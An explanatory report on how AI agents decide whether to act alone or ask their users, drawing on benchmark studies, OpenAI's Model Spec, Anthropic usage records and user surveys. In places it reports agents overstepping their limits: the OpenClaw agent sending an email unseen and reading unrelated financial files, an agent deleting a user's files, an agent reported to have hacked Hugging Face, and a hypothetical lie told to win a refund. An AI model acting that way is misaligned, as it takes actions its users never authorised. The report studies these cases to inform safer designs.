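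Like the entropy measure in the robot experiments, this rule ignores the consequences of being wrong. If the agent is 70% sure that the manager wants it to finish the job alone, a perfect answer raises that probability by 0.3 on average, so the gate allows the question. At 87.5%, the possible rise is only 0.125, so the gate blocks the question even though the answer is worth most at that point. The agents' estimates were also poor. In a sample from three GPT models, the values they calculated for the questions they approved did not correlate with the judge's values. Requests for confirmation also bypassed the gate, and some rejected questions still reached the user. Even with a strict version under the same caps, though, the three models earned 4.6 points less reward than with the cap alone, for the same demand on the user's attention. These results are evidence against this gate, but not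 against weighing what an answer is worth.

### Checking a question against memory

A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step called memory-guided review. When the agent proposes a question, the same language model reviews it in a separate call and approves it, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. For this review, the agent keeps the user's replies word for word and separately summarizes its progress and what its tools have found, with links to the evidence. Keeping these records apart should stop the agent from confusing facts with preferences, such as by assuming that a customer wants a larger size because the shop has it in stock.

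Under the same caps, review cut the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions the judge rated least valuable and 5% of those it rated most valuable. Without memory, the reviewer removed good and bad questions at similar rates. On telecoms tasks, 36% of the questions GPT-6 Astra asked about the customer's phone line were repeats when it had no memory, compared with 1% when it did.

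The review made a serious mistake on shopping tasks by treating the options on a product page as choices the customer had already made. For example, an agent can't learn which waist size to buy from a list of available sizes. Of the questions the review blocked, 95% concerned preferences that only the customer knew. When Zhang and colleagues required the reviewer to justify each block, for example by citing the customer's earlier answer, three models gained 5.2 points of reward. They used this rule only for shopping because it seemed to lower the reward in trials on retail tasks.

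The revised rule could also stop a manager's agent from treating her past approvals as permission to send letters she hasn't read. The agent would have to cite a message in which she gave that permission, or ask her if it couldn't.

### Which models ask well

The eight models differed far more in what they gained from their questions than in how many they asked. The table shows their results without a cap.

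| Model | Reward without asking | Reward with unlimited questions | Attention cost | Points gained per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5 | 74.4 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 36.3 | 66.0 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 46.1 | 4.49 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 4.29 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 29.1 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.4 | 57.0 | 7.75 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 48.9 | 6.72 | 1.6 |
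| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.7 | 20.2 | 3.31 | 0.8 |

On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model that was good at the tasks wasn't necessarily good at asking questions. Grok 4.3 had the second-highest reward without questions but ranked sixth in gain per unit of attention.

A cap of three questions hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's score, which was 74.3 with the cap. If a user would give up three points of reward to save one unit of attention, the best cap was two or three questions for the top three models in the table and one for the rest. A commander should therefore allow more questions to an agent that asks good ones. The ranking is less reliable because OpenAI made both the judge and four of the models, and the judge favoured the wording of OpenAI models slightly more than people did. This bias has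 little effect on comparisons of the same model with and without a cap, and counting questions instead of measuring the attention they take gave similar results.

### What simulated users leave out

A simulated customer replies to every message and has no other work to get back to. The experiment therefore can't show how long a real person takes to recover from an interruption, or how many questions it takes before they start approving things without reading them. The two people who judged the conversations only read transcripts and weren't interrupted themselves. The results also don't measure how much people dislike being left out of a decision, because the agent was rewarded for the outcome whether or not a real customer would have wanted to make the choice.

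The results also depend on how forthcoming the customer is. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question. Adding the memory-guided review raised the reward by 11.7 points with customers who revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions for customers. The researchers don't claim to know which kind of customer is more realistic.

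### When the agent has no questions left

Once an agent had used up its allowance of questions, the software blocked any more and told it to continue with reasonable defaults and its best judgement. That could be dangerous when an agent is about to do something irreversible.

Suppose the manager's agent may ask only one question and uses it to ask "One year or three?" It is still only 70% sure that she wants it to send the letters on its own. Normally it would draft them and wait for her approval, but asking her to approve a draft also counts as a question. The agent can now only send the letters or leave the job undone. As in the earlier example without drafts, sending is the better choice, despite a 30% chance of going against her wishes.

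Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by exempting from the cap any request that the company's policy requires, such as proof of identity or a mandatory confirmation. The experiment therefore tested caps where written rules already protected some important decisions. It doesn't show that a cap is safe for a manager who has written no such rules.

The exempt requests also take up the customer's time. Conversations averaged 3.7 of them, more than the 2.8 optional questions that agents asked without a cap. If each exempt request also counted as one unit, the savings would fall from 73% to 38% with a cap of one question, from 52% to 27% with a cap of two, and from 36% to 17% with a cap of three.

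Average reward measures this risk poorly. The lowest possible score for a task was zero, so an agent that did irreversible damage could not score lower than one that failed to finish. In the contracts example, those two outcomes are 20 points apart.

A safer cap would exempt requests for permission to take steps the agent can't undo, and would have the agent hold off if it got no answer. The manager would then find eleven drafts instead of eleven signed renewals, although the contracts might lapse if she came back too late. Agents in the *AgentAbstain* tests took little account of the stakes, so a developer would do better to list the irreversible actions in advance than to rely on the agent to recognise them.

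## Deployed agents: developers' rules and usage records

OpenAI's published Model Spec contains the rules the company wants its models to follow, including some about what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI released the newest version on 29 October 2026 and explained in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

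Developers write rules for millions of users, so the rules can't include what one manager wants. But they determine what an agent assumes about her before she has said anything, and what it accepts as evidence that she wants something different.

### A scope agreed in advance

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the main rule on autonomy is that the agent and the user must share a clear understanding of its scope. The scope defines:

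- which smaller goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval

Sometimes a product setting determines how much the agent can do without asking. For example, if a programmer has switched on an option to apply code changes automatically, the agent can edit the code without asking. Otherwise, the agent can propose a scope itself. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London and tells the agent to "go ahead and book everything" from a saved travel account. Before booking, the agent lists the flights, hotel and transfers it proposes, adds a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks for corrections. The October 2026 version still has the agent submit this budget and deadline before it books, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

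The user had already authorised the bookings but hadn't mentioned a budget, so the agent guessed one and showed it to the user. Its message is a back-brief that covers autonomy as well as the task. For the contracts, the agent might write: "I'll renew the nine contracts whose prices haven't gone up, for one year each, and send the letters from your account on Thursday. I'll leave the other two to you, and I'll stop if a supplier changes its terms. Is that right?" The manager can settle everything with one reply, but if she is hurried she may approve the plan without noticing a line she would have changed.

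OpenAI wants a scope to resolve the most consequential uncertainties and prevent unnecessary questions, which is close to choosing questions by the value of their answers. It also warns against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial steps, because they may start confirming everything automatically. Once the user agrees to a scope, the agent must stay within it, even if leaving it would be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish the job within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it must ask the user.

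The 2025 version also describes storing a scope as a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Software can then enforce those limits without relying on the model's judgement, although it can't easily enforce an instruction like "stop if the terms look unusual". Every scope needs an expiry time, after which the agent does nothing until the user confirms a new scope. An agent that passes work to other agents must hold them to the same scope. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the 2026 version adds a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating.

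### The desktop and the inbox

In an example from the 2025 version, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the agent misunderstands and deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the agent to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Here the agent should ask before deleting the files, since deletion fits only one reading of the request, while moving them into folders fits most readings and is easy to reverse.

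In 2026, OpenAI replaced the list of risks that contained this example. The old list separated misaligned goals, which included misunderstanding the task, from mistakes in carrying it out. The new one has a single category for failures that originate with the model. The distinction is worth keeping, as thezvi would have preferred. A clarifying question can prevent an agent from deleting files that the user wanted sorted, but it doesn't help when the agent knows it should sort them and puts them in the wrong folders.

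Under the 2025 rules, a model that is only answering an unclear request should give a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. If it is also acting and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. For the contracts, these rules again favour drafting and waiting.

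OpenAI also tells models to avoid trivial questions by assuming that a user has roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person. This assumption works for preferences nearly everyone shares, such as not losing their files, but is less useful when reasonable people differ, as two managers might over whether to read letters before they go out.

An agent should lean towards asking before a potentially costly action in these cases:

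- The instruction doesn't seem to fit what the user is trying to achieve.
- The user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not".
- It isn't clear who wrote the instruction, for example because the user pasted it from a web page.

Even a plain instruction may not settle how much the agent can do alone. In another example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The approved response is to offer to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user has named both actions, so there is little doubt about the task, but OpenAI has the agent check before doing something that would be hard to undo. This protects users who hadn't thought it through, though users who meant exactly what they said have to repeat themselves.

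### Permission and its unstated conditions

Several examples in the 2026 version concern users who have given permission, but not for what the agent is about to do. In one that Clubic describes, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. When the supplier's bank details change, the agent has to stop even if the invoice is within the limit, because such a change is a common sign of fraud and the user assumed the money was going to the usual supplier. Similarly, the manager's agent, told to "send any renewal that costs up to 3% more than last year", should stop if a supplier offers the old price but adds a clause that makes the contract impossible to cancel.

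Another user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee waived "by any means", but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The agent shouldn't read the user's phrase as permission to lie, so it may not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

An earlier instruction can also conflict with a later one. Suppose a user has asked the agent to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and then orders a chocolate cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the agent should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, the agent shouldn't ask, because the earlier instruction was about impulse buying. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The objection is reasonable, since someone who asks for help resisting temptation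 wants the agent to have some authority over their later self, and OpenAI's rule always lets them override the earlier instruction with one extra message.

The agent may also use what it already knows about someone, within limits. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that when the agent helps a user compare job offers, it can apply a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. But if an agent ordering pad thai finds an old email in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy, it should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to ignore the email or to add the note without asking.

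The job comparison is only advice, so the user can correct a wrong assumption before anything happens. The food order sends private medical information to a stranger.

The new version also limits how far an agent may rely on its own predictions. According to thezvi, OpenAI wants the model to raise things a user might overlook, such as the regret that may follow an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will choose as a choice the user has made. Harms worried about an agent so confident in its model of the commander that it overrides her. This rule directly forbids that, but it only works if the agent follows it.

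### Who can set a rule aside

OpenAI ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Users and developers can't override a root-level rule, and they can override a user-level rule only by saying so explicitly. The model can drop a guideline just because of context or the user's history.

In 2025, OpenAI's root-level rule on side effects required the agent to minimise them, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer steps it could reverse itself. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. In October 2026, OpenAI moved the rule to user level. thezvi regrets the move but passes on an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that little changes in practice given what users could already do. For instance, a user could already accept particular side effects when agreeing to a scope.

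"Explicitly" is the important word for an agent estimating how much autonomy its manager wants. The manager can now tell the agent not to worry about side effects, but the agent shouldn't infer from her past approvals or impatient tone that she would waive the rule. OpenAI has in effect decided that some kinds of evidence about autonomy aren't enough, however strong they are.

A developer can override the rule too. OpenAI's ranking also places a developer's instructions above a user's when they conflict, and users often can't see the developer's instructions. The company that built the manager's agent may therefore have widened or narrowed its autonomy without her knowledge. If the developer's instructions prevent the agent from doing what she asks, it should tell her so, or she may assume that it has misunderstood.

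### Doubt as the reason to ask

Anthropic also guides its Claude models with written principles, which it calls a constitution. thezvi describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to train models to recognise their own uncertainty.

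Some agents check their plan against an agreed scope and ask when the next step is outside it, while others have learned to recognise when they are unsure how to proceed and ask then. If the manager's agent is wrongly certain that she wants the letters sent, it won't ask out of doubt, but a scope that excludes sending letters will still stop it. However, a scope covers only what someone thought to include. If two contracts turn out to be duplicates and the scope doesn't mention cancelling, an agent that notices its own doubt is more likely to raise the matter than to renew both.

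The companies use more than one of these. OpenAI also wants models to ask when a user's goals are unclear, and Anthropic describes recognising uncertainty as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires users to approve each action.

The new Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect it, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The update followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Infobae reports that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on the Spec's principles but hasn't said when it will publish results.

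Learning every example might not prepare a model for a hard case. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have several independent reasons for the same answer, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to decide when the reasons conflict. The reasons agree in the invented bereavement example, because the lie would be wrong whatever autonomy the user had granted. "Sort out the supplier contracts before Friday" is harder, because the agent could reasonably send the letters or wait.

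### What Anthropic counted

Usage records show what agents and their commanders do in real work. Anthropic studied records from two sources, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions, and it used 500,000 of them to compare simple and complex tasks. From other companies' software built on its models, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. It couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it analysed each one separately, using the context available at the time of the call.

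To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations by complexity, risk and human involvement instead of reading them themselves. They checked this method against internal data where they could. When Claude classified an action as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right. But it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the figures on human involvement are upper limits.

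One measure was the length of a turn, meaning how long Claude worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and then it fell somewhat. The rise was gradual, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so the company thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed.

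Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks among Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. That may be true, but their commanders may not want them to take more.

### How supervision changes with experience

Claude Code users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. They can also interrupt the agent at any time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

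Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt later. Experienced users let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt when something goes wrong. On the five-role scale, they move from approver towards observer, although they interrupt nearly one turn in ten, which is often for an observer.

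Other factors could explain part of the pattern. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. An agent on auto-approval may also work longer in each turn, which leaves more time for an interruption. And because approval of every step is the default, some users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start but found the setting only later.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may never have used it that heavily, in which case the higher rate of auto-approval partly reflects who stayed. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. That is fewer than two sessions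 per person on average, so the sample is better for describing users in general than for tracking how one person's preferences change.

These records are a reason for the manager's agent to keep updating its estimate of how much autonomy she wants. If she is like these users, she may want the agent to have twice as much autonomy next year, or she may want it to stop asking but make its work easier to watch. The agent can ask her: "You've approved the last twenty without changes. Should I start sending them and give you a daily list, or keep showing you each one?"

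### When the commander says nothing

Once a commander stops approving each step, the agent mostly gets no feedback. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns pass without interrupting, either because they watched and were satisfied or possibly because they weren't watching.

The contracts example shows how little an agent can learn from silence. The agent is 70% sure that the manager wants it to finish the job alone, and it needs to be more than 87.5% sure before sending the letters. It writes in its log, "I'll send these this evening unless you stop me." If the manager wants the job finished, she won't object. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if she wants to approve the letters first, she will object 80% of the time when she is watching the log and never when she isn't, and that there is an even chance she is watching today.

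If she doesn't object, the agent should raise its estimate from 70% to 79.5%, which isn't enough to send the letters. If it repeats the notice and treats each silence as independent evidence, its estimate passes 91% after the third notice, and it sends them. But a manager who wasn't watching at ten o'clock may not have been watching at noon either. If she is either watching all day or not at all, the estimate can't rise above 82.4%, no matter how many notices she leaves unanswered.

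Finding out whether she is reading the log would help more. If she replies to any other message in it, the agent knows she is, and her silence about the plan then raises the estimate to 92.1%, enough to send the letters. The agent could also ask, "Are you following this today?" That question is about her ability to supervise, but the agent can also use her answer to decide how much weight to give her silence about its autonomy. Asking her directly whether she wants to read the letters would usually be simpler.

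Watching an agent is harder when one person is running several. In the shared-attention model, time the commander gives to one agent is unavailable to the others, and this includes time spent watching. The rate of interruptions per turn doesn't show how many other agents the person was supervising.

### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by their cause. The table gives the most common reasons.

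| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
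| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of Claude's reasons for stopping concern the task. Only the stops for approval (11%) and some of the requests for access are plainly about autonomy. Claude Code already asks for permission by default, so the model may have less reason to ask in its own words. When Claude offers a choice between approaches, the user acts as a consultant rather than an approver.

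In 7% of the interruptions, people wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the program by hand or releasing it. Claude may have been about to take that step, or may still have been working when they were ready. Either way, it could have asked early on, "Do you want to release this yourself?"

### Whether a question was needed

Claude asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster than people's interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect the results, according to Anthropic.

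A log can't show whether a question was necessary, because it doesn't include what would have happened without the question. A question can be worth asking even if the user simply confirms what the agent was going to do. Suppose the manager's agent is 95% sure that she wants the letters sent. In the earlier example, a perfect answer was worth 1.4 points at that probability, so the agent should ask if an interruption loses 1 point. In 19 cases out of 20 she will tell it to go ahead, and the question will look like a waste of her time, but the agent should still ask because of the one case in which she doesn't want the letters sent.

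Questions that the agent should have asked but didn't are even harder to find. When a user interrupts to supply technical context, the agent might have avoided the interruption by asking, or it might have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. If the agent misjudges how much autonomy it has and nobody notices, the log records a turn that ended normally. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of users, soon after a session, which questions they were glad to get and which steps they would have liked to approve.

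There is some evidence that people give agents less freedom where mistakes matter more. In the sample of tool calls, Anthropic had Claude score each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while those that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests rather than real work. But humans were involved in only 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, partly because nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time. So if a commander stops checking each step of a long job, the agent shouldn't assume the commander has decided that each step is safe.

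Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is much like sending a supplier a renewal. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and people use Claude Code for little else. A programmer can let an agent change code without reading the changes, because they can test the result and restore the old version if it fails. They might still want to read every word of a letter that commits the company for a year.

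## Surveys and user studies: how much autonomy people want

Before asking anything, an agent could assume that its commander wants the level of autonomy most people want for that type of task. Most recorded usage is in programming, so usage records are a poor guide to what people want for other tasks. Surveys cover a wider range of jobs.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 activities, such as booking travel, keeping track of medication and reviewing job applicants, with five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen activity from each area. The main question was how much of the activity they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

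Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Workplace tasks averaged 1.96, physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. The averages hide a lot of disagreement:

| Area | Average | Wanted the AI to do none of it | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

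More than a third of the answers were at one extreme or the other, but an agent that treated everyone as average would do about half of each person's financial chores. One of the financial activities was managing subscription cancellations or renewals, which is close to the contracts job. But each activity got fewer than 60 ratings on average, so Wheeler and colleagues didn't compare the ratings of individual activities.

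People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a score 0.47 points higher on the main question. People who had already used AI for the same activity scored 0.16 points higher. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted the agent to do slightly less. A manager who enjoys negotiating with suppliers, for example, may want to keep that part of the job however good the agent is at it. Privacy concerns and general attitudes to AI made no measurable difference after the adjustment.

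### Work, involvement, leadership and authority

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people make four separate judgements when they delegate:

- Execution: how much of the work the agent does.
- Collaboration: how closely the person stays involved.
- Leadership: how far the agent directs the work.
- Authority: who has the final say on important steps.

People who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the work, but people's ratings for collaboration were unrelated to how much work they wanted it to do. Someone can therefore want an agent to do nearly everything and still expect to be closely involved. The evidence on collaboration is a little indirect, because people rated how much collaboration the task would need, not how much they would like.

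The survey had no rating scale for authority. The idea came from written answers about how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of 2,156 answers explicitly kept this kind of control, which is weak support for the paper's claim that people often wanted it. But the question didn't mention approval, so some people may have taken it for granted.

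A single level of autonomy can't show which decisions a manager wants to make herself. Suppose two managers both want the agent to do "a lot" of the contracts job. The first wants it to prepare all eleven letters and let her read them before they go out. The second wants to deal with two difficult suppliers herself and never see the other nine letters. Both score 3, but sending nine letters unread would be right for the second manager and wrong for the first. Feng and colleagues' five roles distinguish an approver from an observer, but no single role fits the second manager, who is an operator for two contracts and an observer for nine. The agent could find this out by asking, "Which of these decisions do you want to make yourself?"

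### Predicting a level from the task

For *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people, most of them in Germany, how much autonomy a car's assistant should have for each of 14 functions. At level 0, the driver acts without help. The assistant makes suggestions at level 1, acts with the driver's approval at level 2, acts unless the driver vetoes it at level 3, and acts on its own at level 4. People could choose more than one level.

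Most averages were between 1 and 2. The highest were 2.77 for giving a weather update and 2.48 for adjusting the ambient lighting. Sending a text message averaged 1.15 and starting a film 0.53.

Participants also rated each function on twelve features. The higher the level people chose for a function, the lower they rated its safety risk, social risk (such as embarrassment) and threat to privacy on average, and the higher they rated its potential to improve safety. Zepf and colleagues then trained several models to predict the levels from these ratings. To find out which features mattered, they shuffled the ratings for one feature at a time and measured how much worse one of the best models became. Safety risk mattered most, followed by social risk and improved safety, all ahead of privacy.

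The predictions were weak. The two best models had average F1 scores of 0.41 and 0.42, while always naming all five levels would have scored 0.37. A model given only the function's identity, without any ratings, scored 0.43. On functions missing from their training data, the models scored about 0.39, barely better than naming every level.

The models were better at ranking unfamiliar functions. The correlation between their predicted rankings and the actual ones was 0.61 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. But they underestimated the differences between functions. One model's predicted averages ranged only from 1.42 to 2.03, while the actual averages ranged from 0.51 to 2.81.

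Zepf and colleagues also broke down the variation in people's preferences. Differences between functions accounted for 20%, and differences between people for another 20%. The other 60% combined random noise and individual preferences about particular functions, such as one driver's dislike of letting the car choose the music. So even a perfect model of the task would leave most of the variation unexplained.

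### From survey to starting estimate

An agent can still use a prediction like this to help rank the steps of a job by risk. It can then start with more freedom on the safer steps and adjust as it learns about the manager.

The starting estimate also affects whether the agent should ask at all. In the contracts example, the agent began 70% sure that the manager wanted it to finish the job alone. Suppose it began instead at 11.1%, the share of answers about workplace tasks that were "the entire amount" in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. This is only a rough substitute, because someone who wants the agent to do all the work may still want to approve it. If the manager then says "just handle it", with the same chance of a careless reply as before, the estimate rises to 36%, compared with 91% in the original example. A perfectly reliable answer is worth only 0.44 points, down from 2.8.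 If interrupting her loses 1 point, the agent should draft the letters and wait for her approval without asking how much autonomy she wants. A manager who wanted the job finished would then keep getting drafts to approve until she told the agent otherwise.

A few answers from a person can improve predictions of what they will allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people imagined training a future assistant and decided which personal data it could share. A model predicted their decisions with 66.9% accuracy without any of the person's earlier decisions. Adding decisions on one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system was right 85.1% of the time.

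Wu and colleagues emphasise how similar people's decisions often were, but *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses their data, emphasises that few requests got the same verdict from everyone. Both descriptions fit a starting estimate that is right two times out of three. People could also answer "Yes, but ask me next time", which lets the agent act now without permission to repeat the action. The manager's agent could offer her the same choice when it asks about the letters. But sharing data in an imagined situation is a narrow kind of autonomy, and the estimate's accuracy might be quite different for signing contracts.

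### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, watched twenty computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run programs and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
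|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised concerns about this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. In the planning task, it saved the schedule as a file without telling the students, which surprised eight of them. Several were also uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the deadline.

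The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the agent does the work well but the person regrets that it acted without their authorisation. Yet the task was to write and send an email, so the students had arguably authorised the agent to send it. One of them admitted telling the agent to send it, but still wanted a check because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". So telling an agent to do something may not settle who has the final say.

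The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some students may have been unhappy with its quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and a different agent might have shown them the email. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. They cite the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. In that task, though, OpenClaw only gave advice and submitted nothing, so the comparison supports a distinction between advice and action but can't separate the effect of stakes from that of irreversibility. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways.

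The students' reaction seems to conflict with the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which communication was among the areas people were most willing to delegate. But the communication activities in that survey included drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations, none of which involves sending anything. A single starting estimate for "communication" is therefore too broad, and the agent needs separate estimates for drafting and sending.

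### Asking only when there is a risk

An agent could also act alone most of the time and ask only when it detects a risk. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people in the United States. Participants supplied real personal details, including some they wanted to keep private. An agent then wrote messages for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

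One group had to approve every message. Another could only watch as the agent sent everything itself. In the third group, the agent sent messages itself but stopped for approval when a second model detected something that might be sensitive. The researchers call this risk-contingent autonomy. They also varied what information the agent had about the person.

When the agent had all the information, people with the risk-contingent agent reported 0.79 points less concern about privacy and 0.49 points more trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they actually had less control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval are tiring. Full autonomy made no significant difference to trust or concern.

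The benefits depended on how much the agent knew. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regression gives these differences between risk-contingent autonomy and approving every message:

| What the agent knew | Privacy concern | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the person supplied | −0.79 | +0.49 |
| Everything except the private details | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Nothing | +1.03 | −0.10 |

Risk-contingent autonomy was associated with more concern when the agent had nothing private to reveal. Perhaps hearing that the agent would watch for leaks reminded people of a risk they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

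Feeling in control didn't clearly make people better at protecting their privacy. When the agent knew everything, its messages revealed at least one private detail about every participant. With the risk-contingent agent, 68% of people noticed sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. Zhang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but with 50 people in each group, the difference between 68% and 62% is three people. Of those who noticed, 28 people with the risk-contingent agent removed at least one private detail, compared with 30 who approved every message. The detector missed about 16% of the messages that contained private details.

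For the contracts, this is modest evidence that the manager might prefer an agent that sends routine renewals and stops at unusual ones. But the researchers assigned each person a level of autonomy and measured their trust. They didn't measure which level each person would have chosen, and the manager may trust the agent completely and still want to sign the letters herself.

### Stated wishes and actual use

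People who answer a survey about an imagined agent don't have to deal with its questions or its mistakes. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that such answers may not match the decisions people make in the moment. People at work also have to follow their employer's rules about authority and accountability, as *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out. The manager's company may require her signature whatever she prefers.

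People may not know the best way to convey their wishes either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on preferences in general, compared an AI agent that learned from people's descriptions with one that learned from their choices. For about three-quarters of participants, the agent that learned from choices did at least as well. Many participants didn't realise which agent worked better for them and delegated to the worse one. The manager's agent should therefore pay attention to what she does as well as what she says, though her approval of the letter doesn't prove that she read it.

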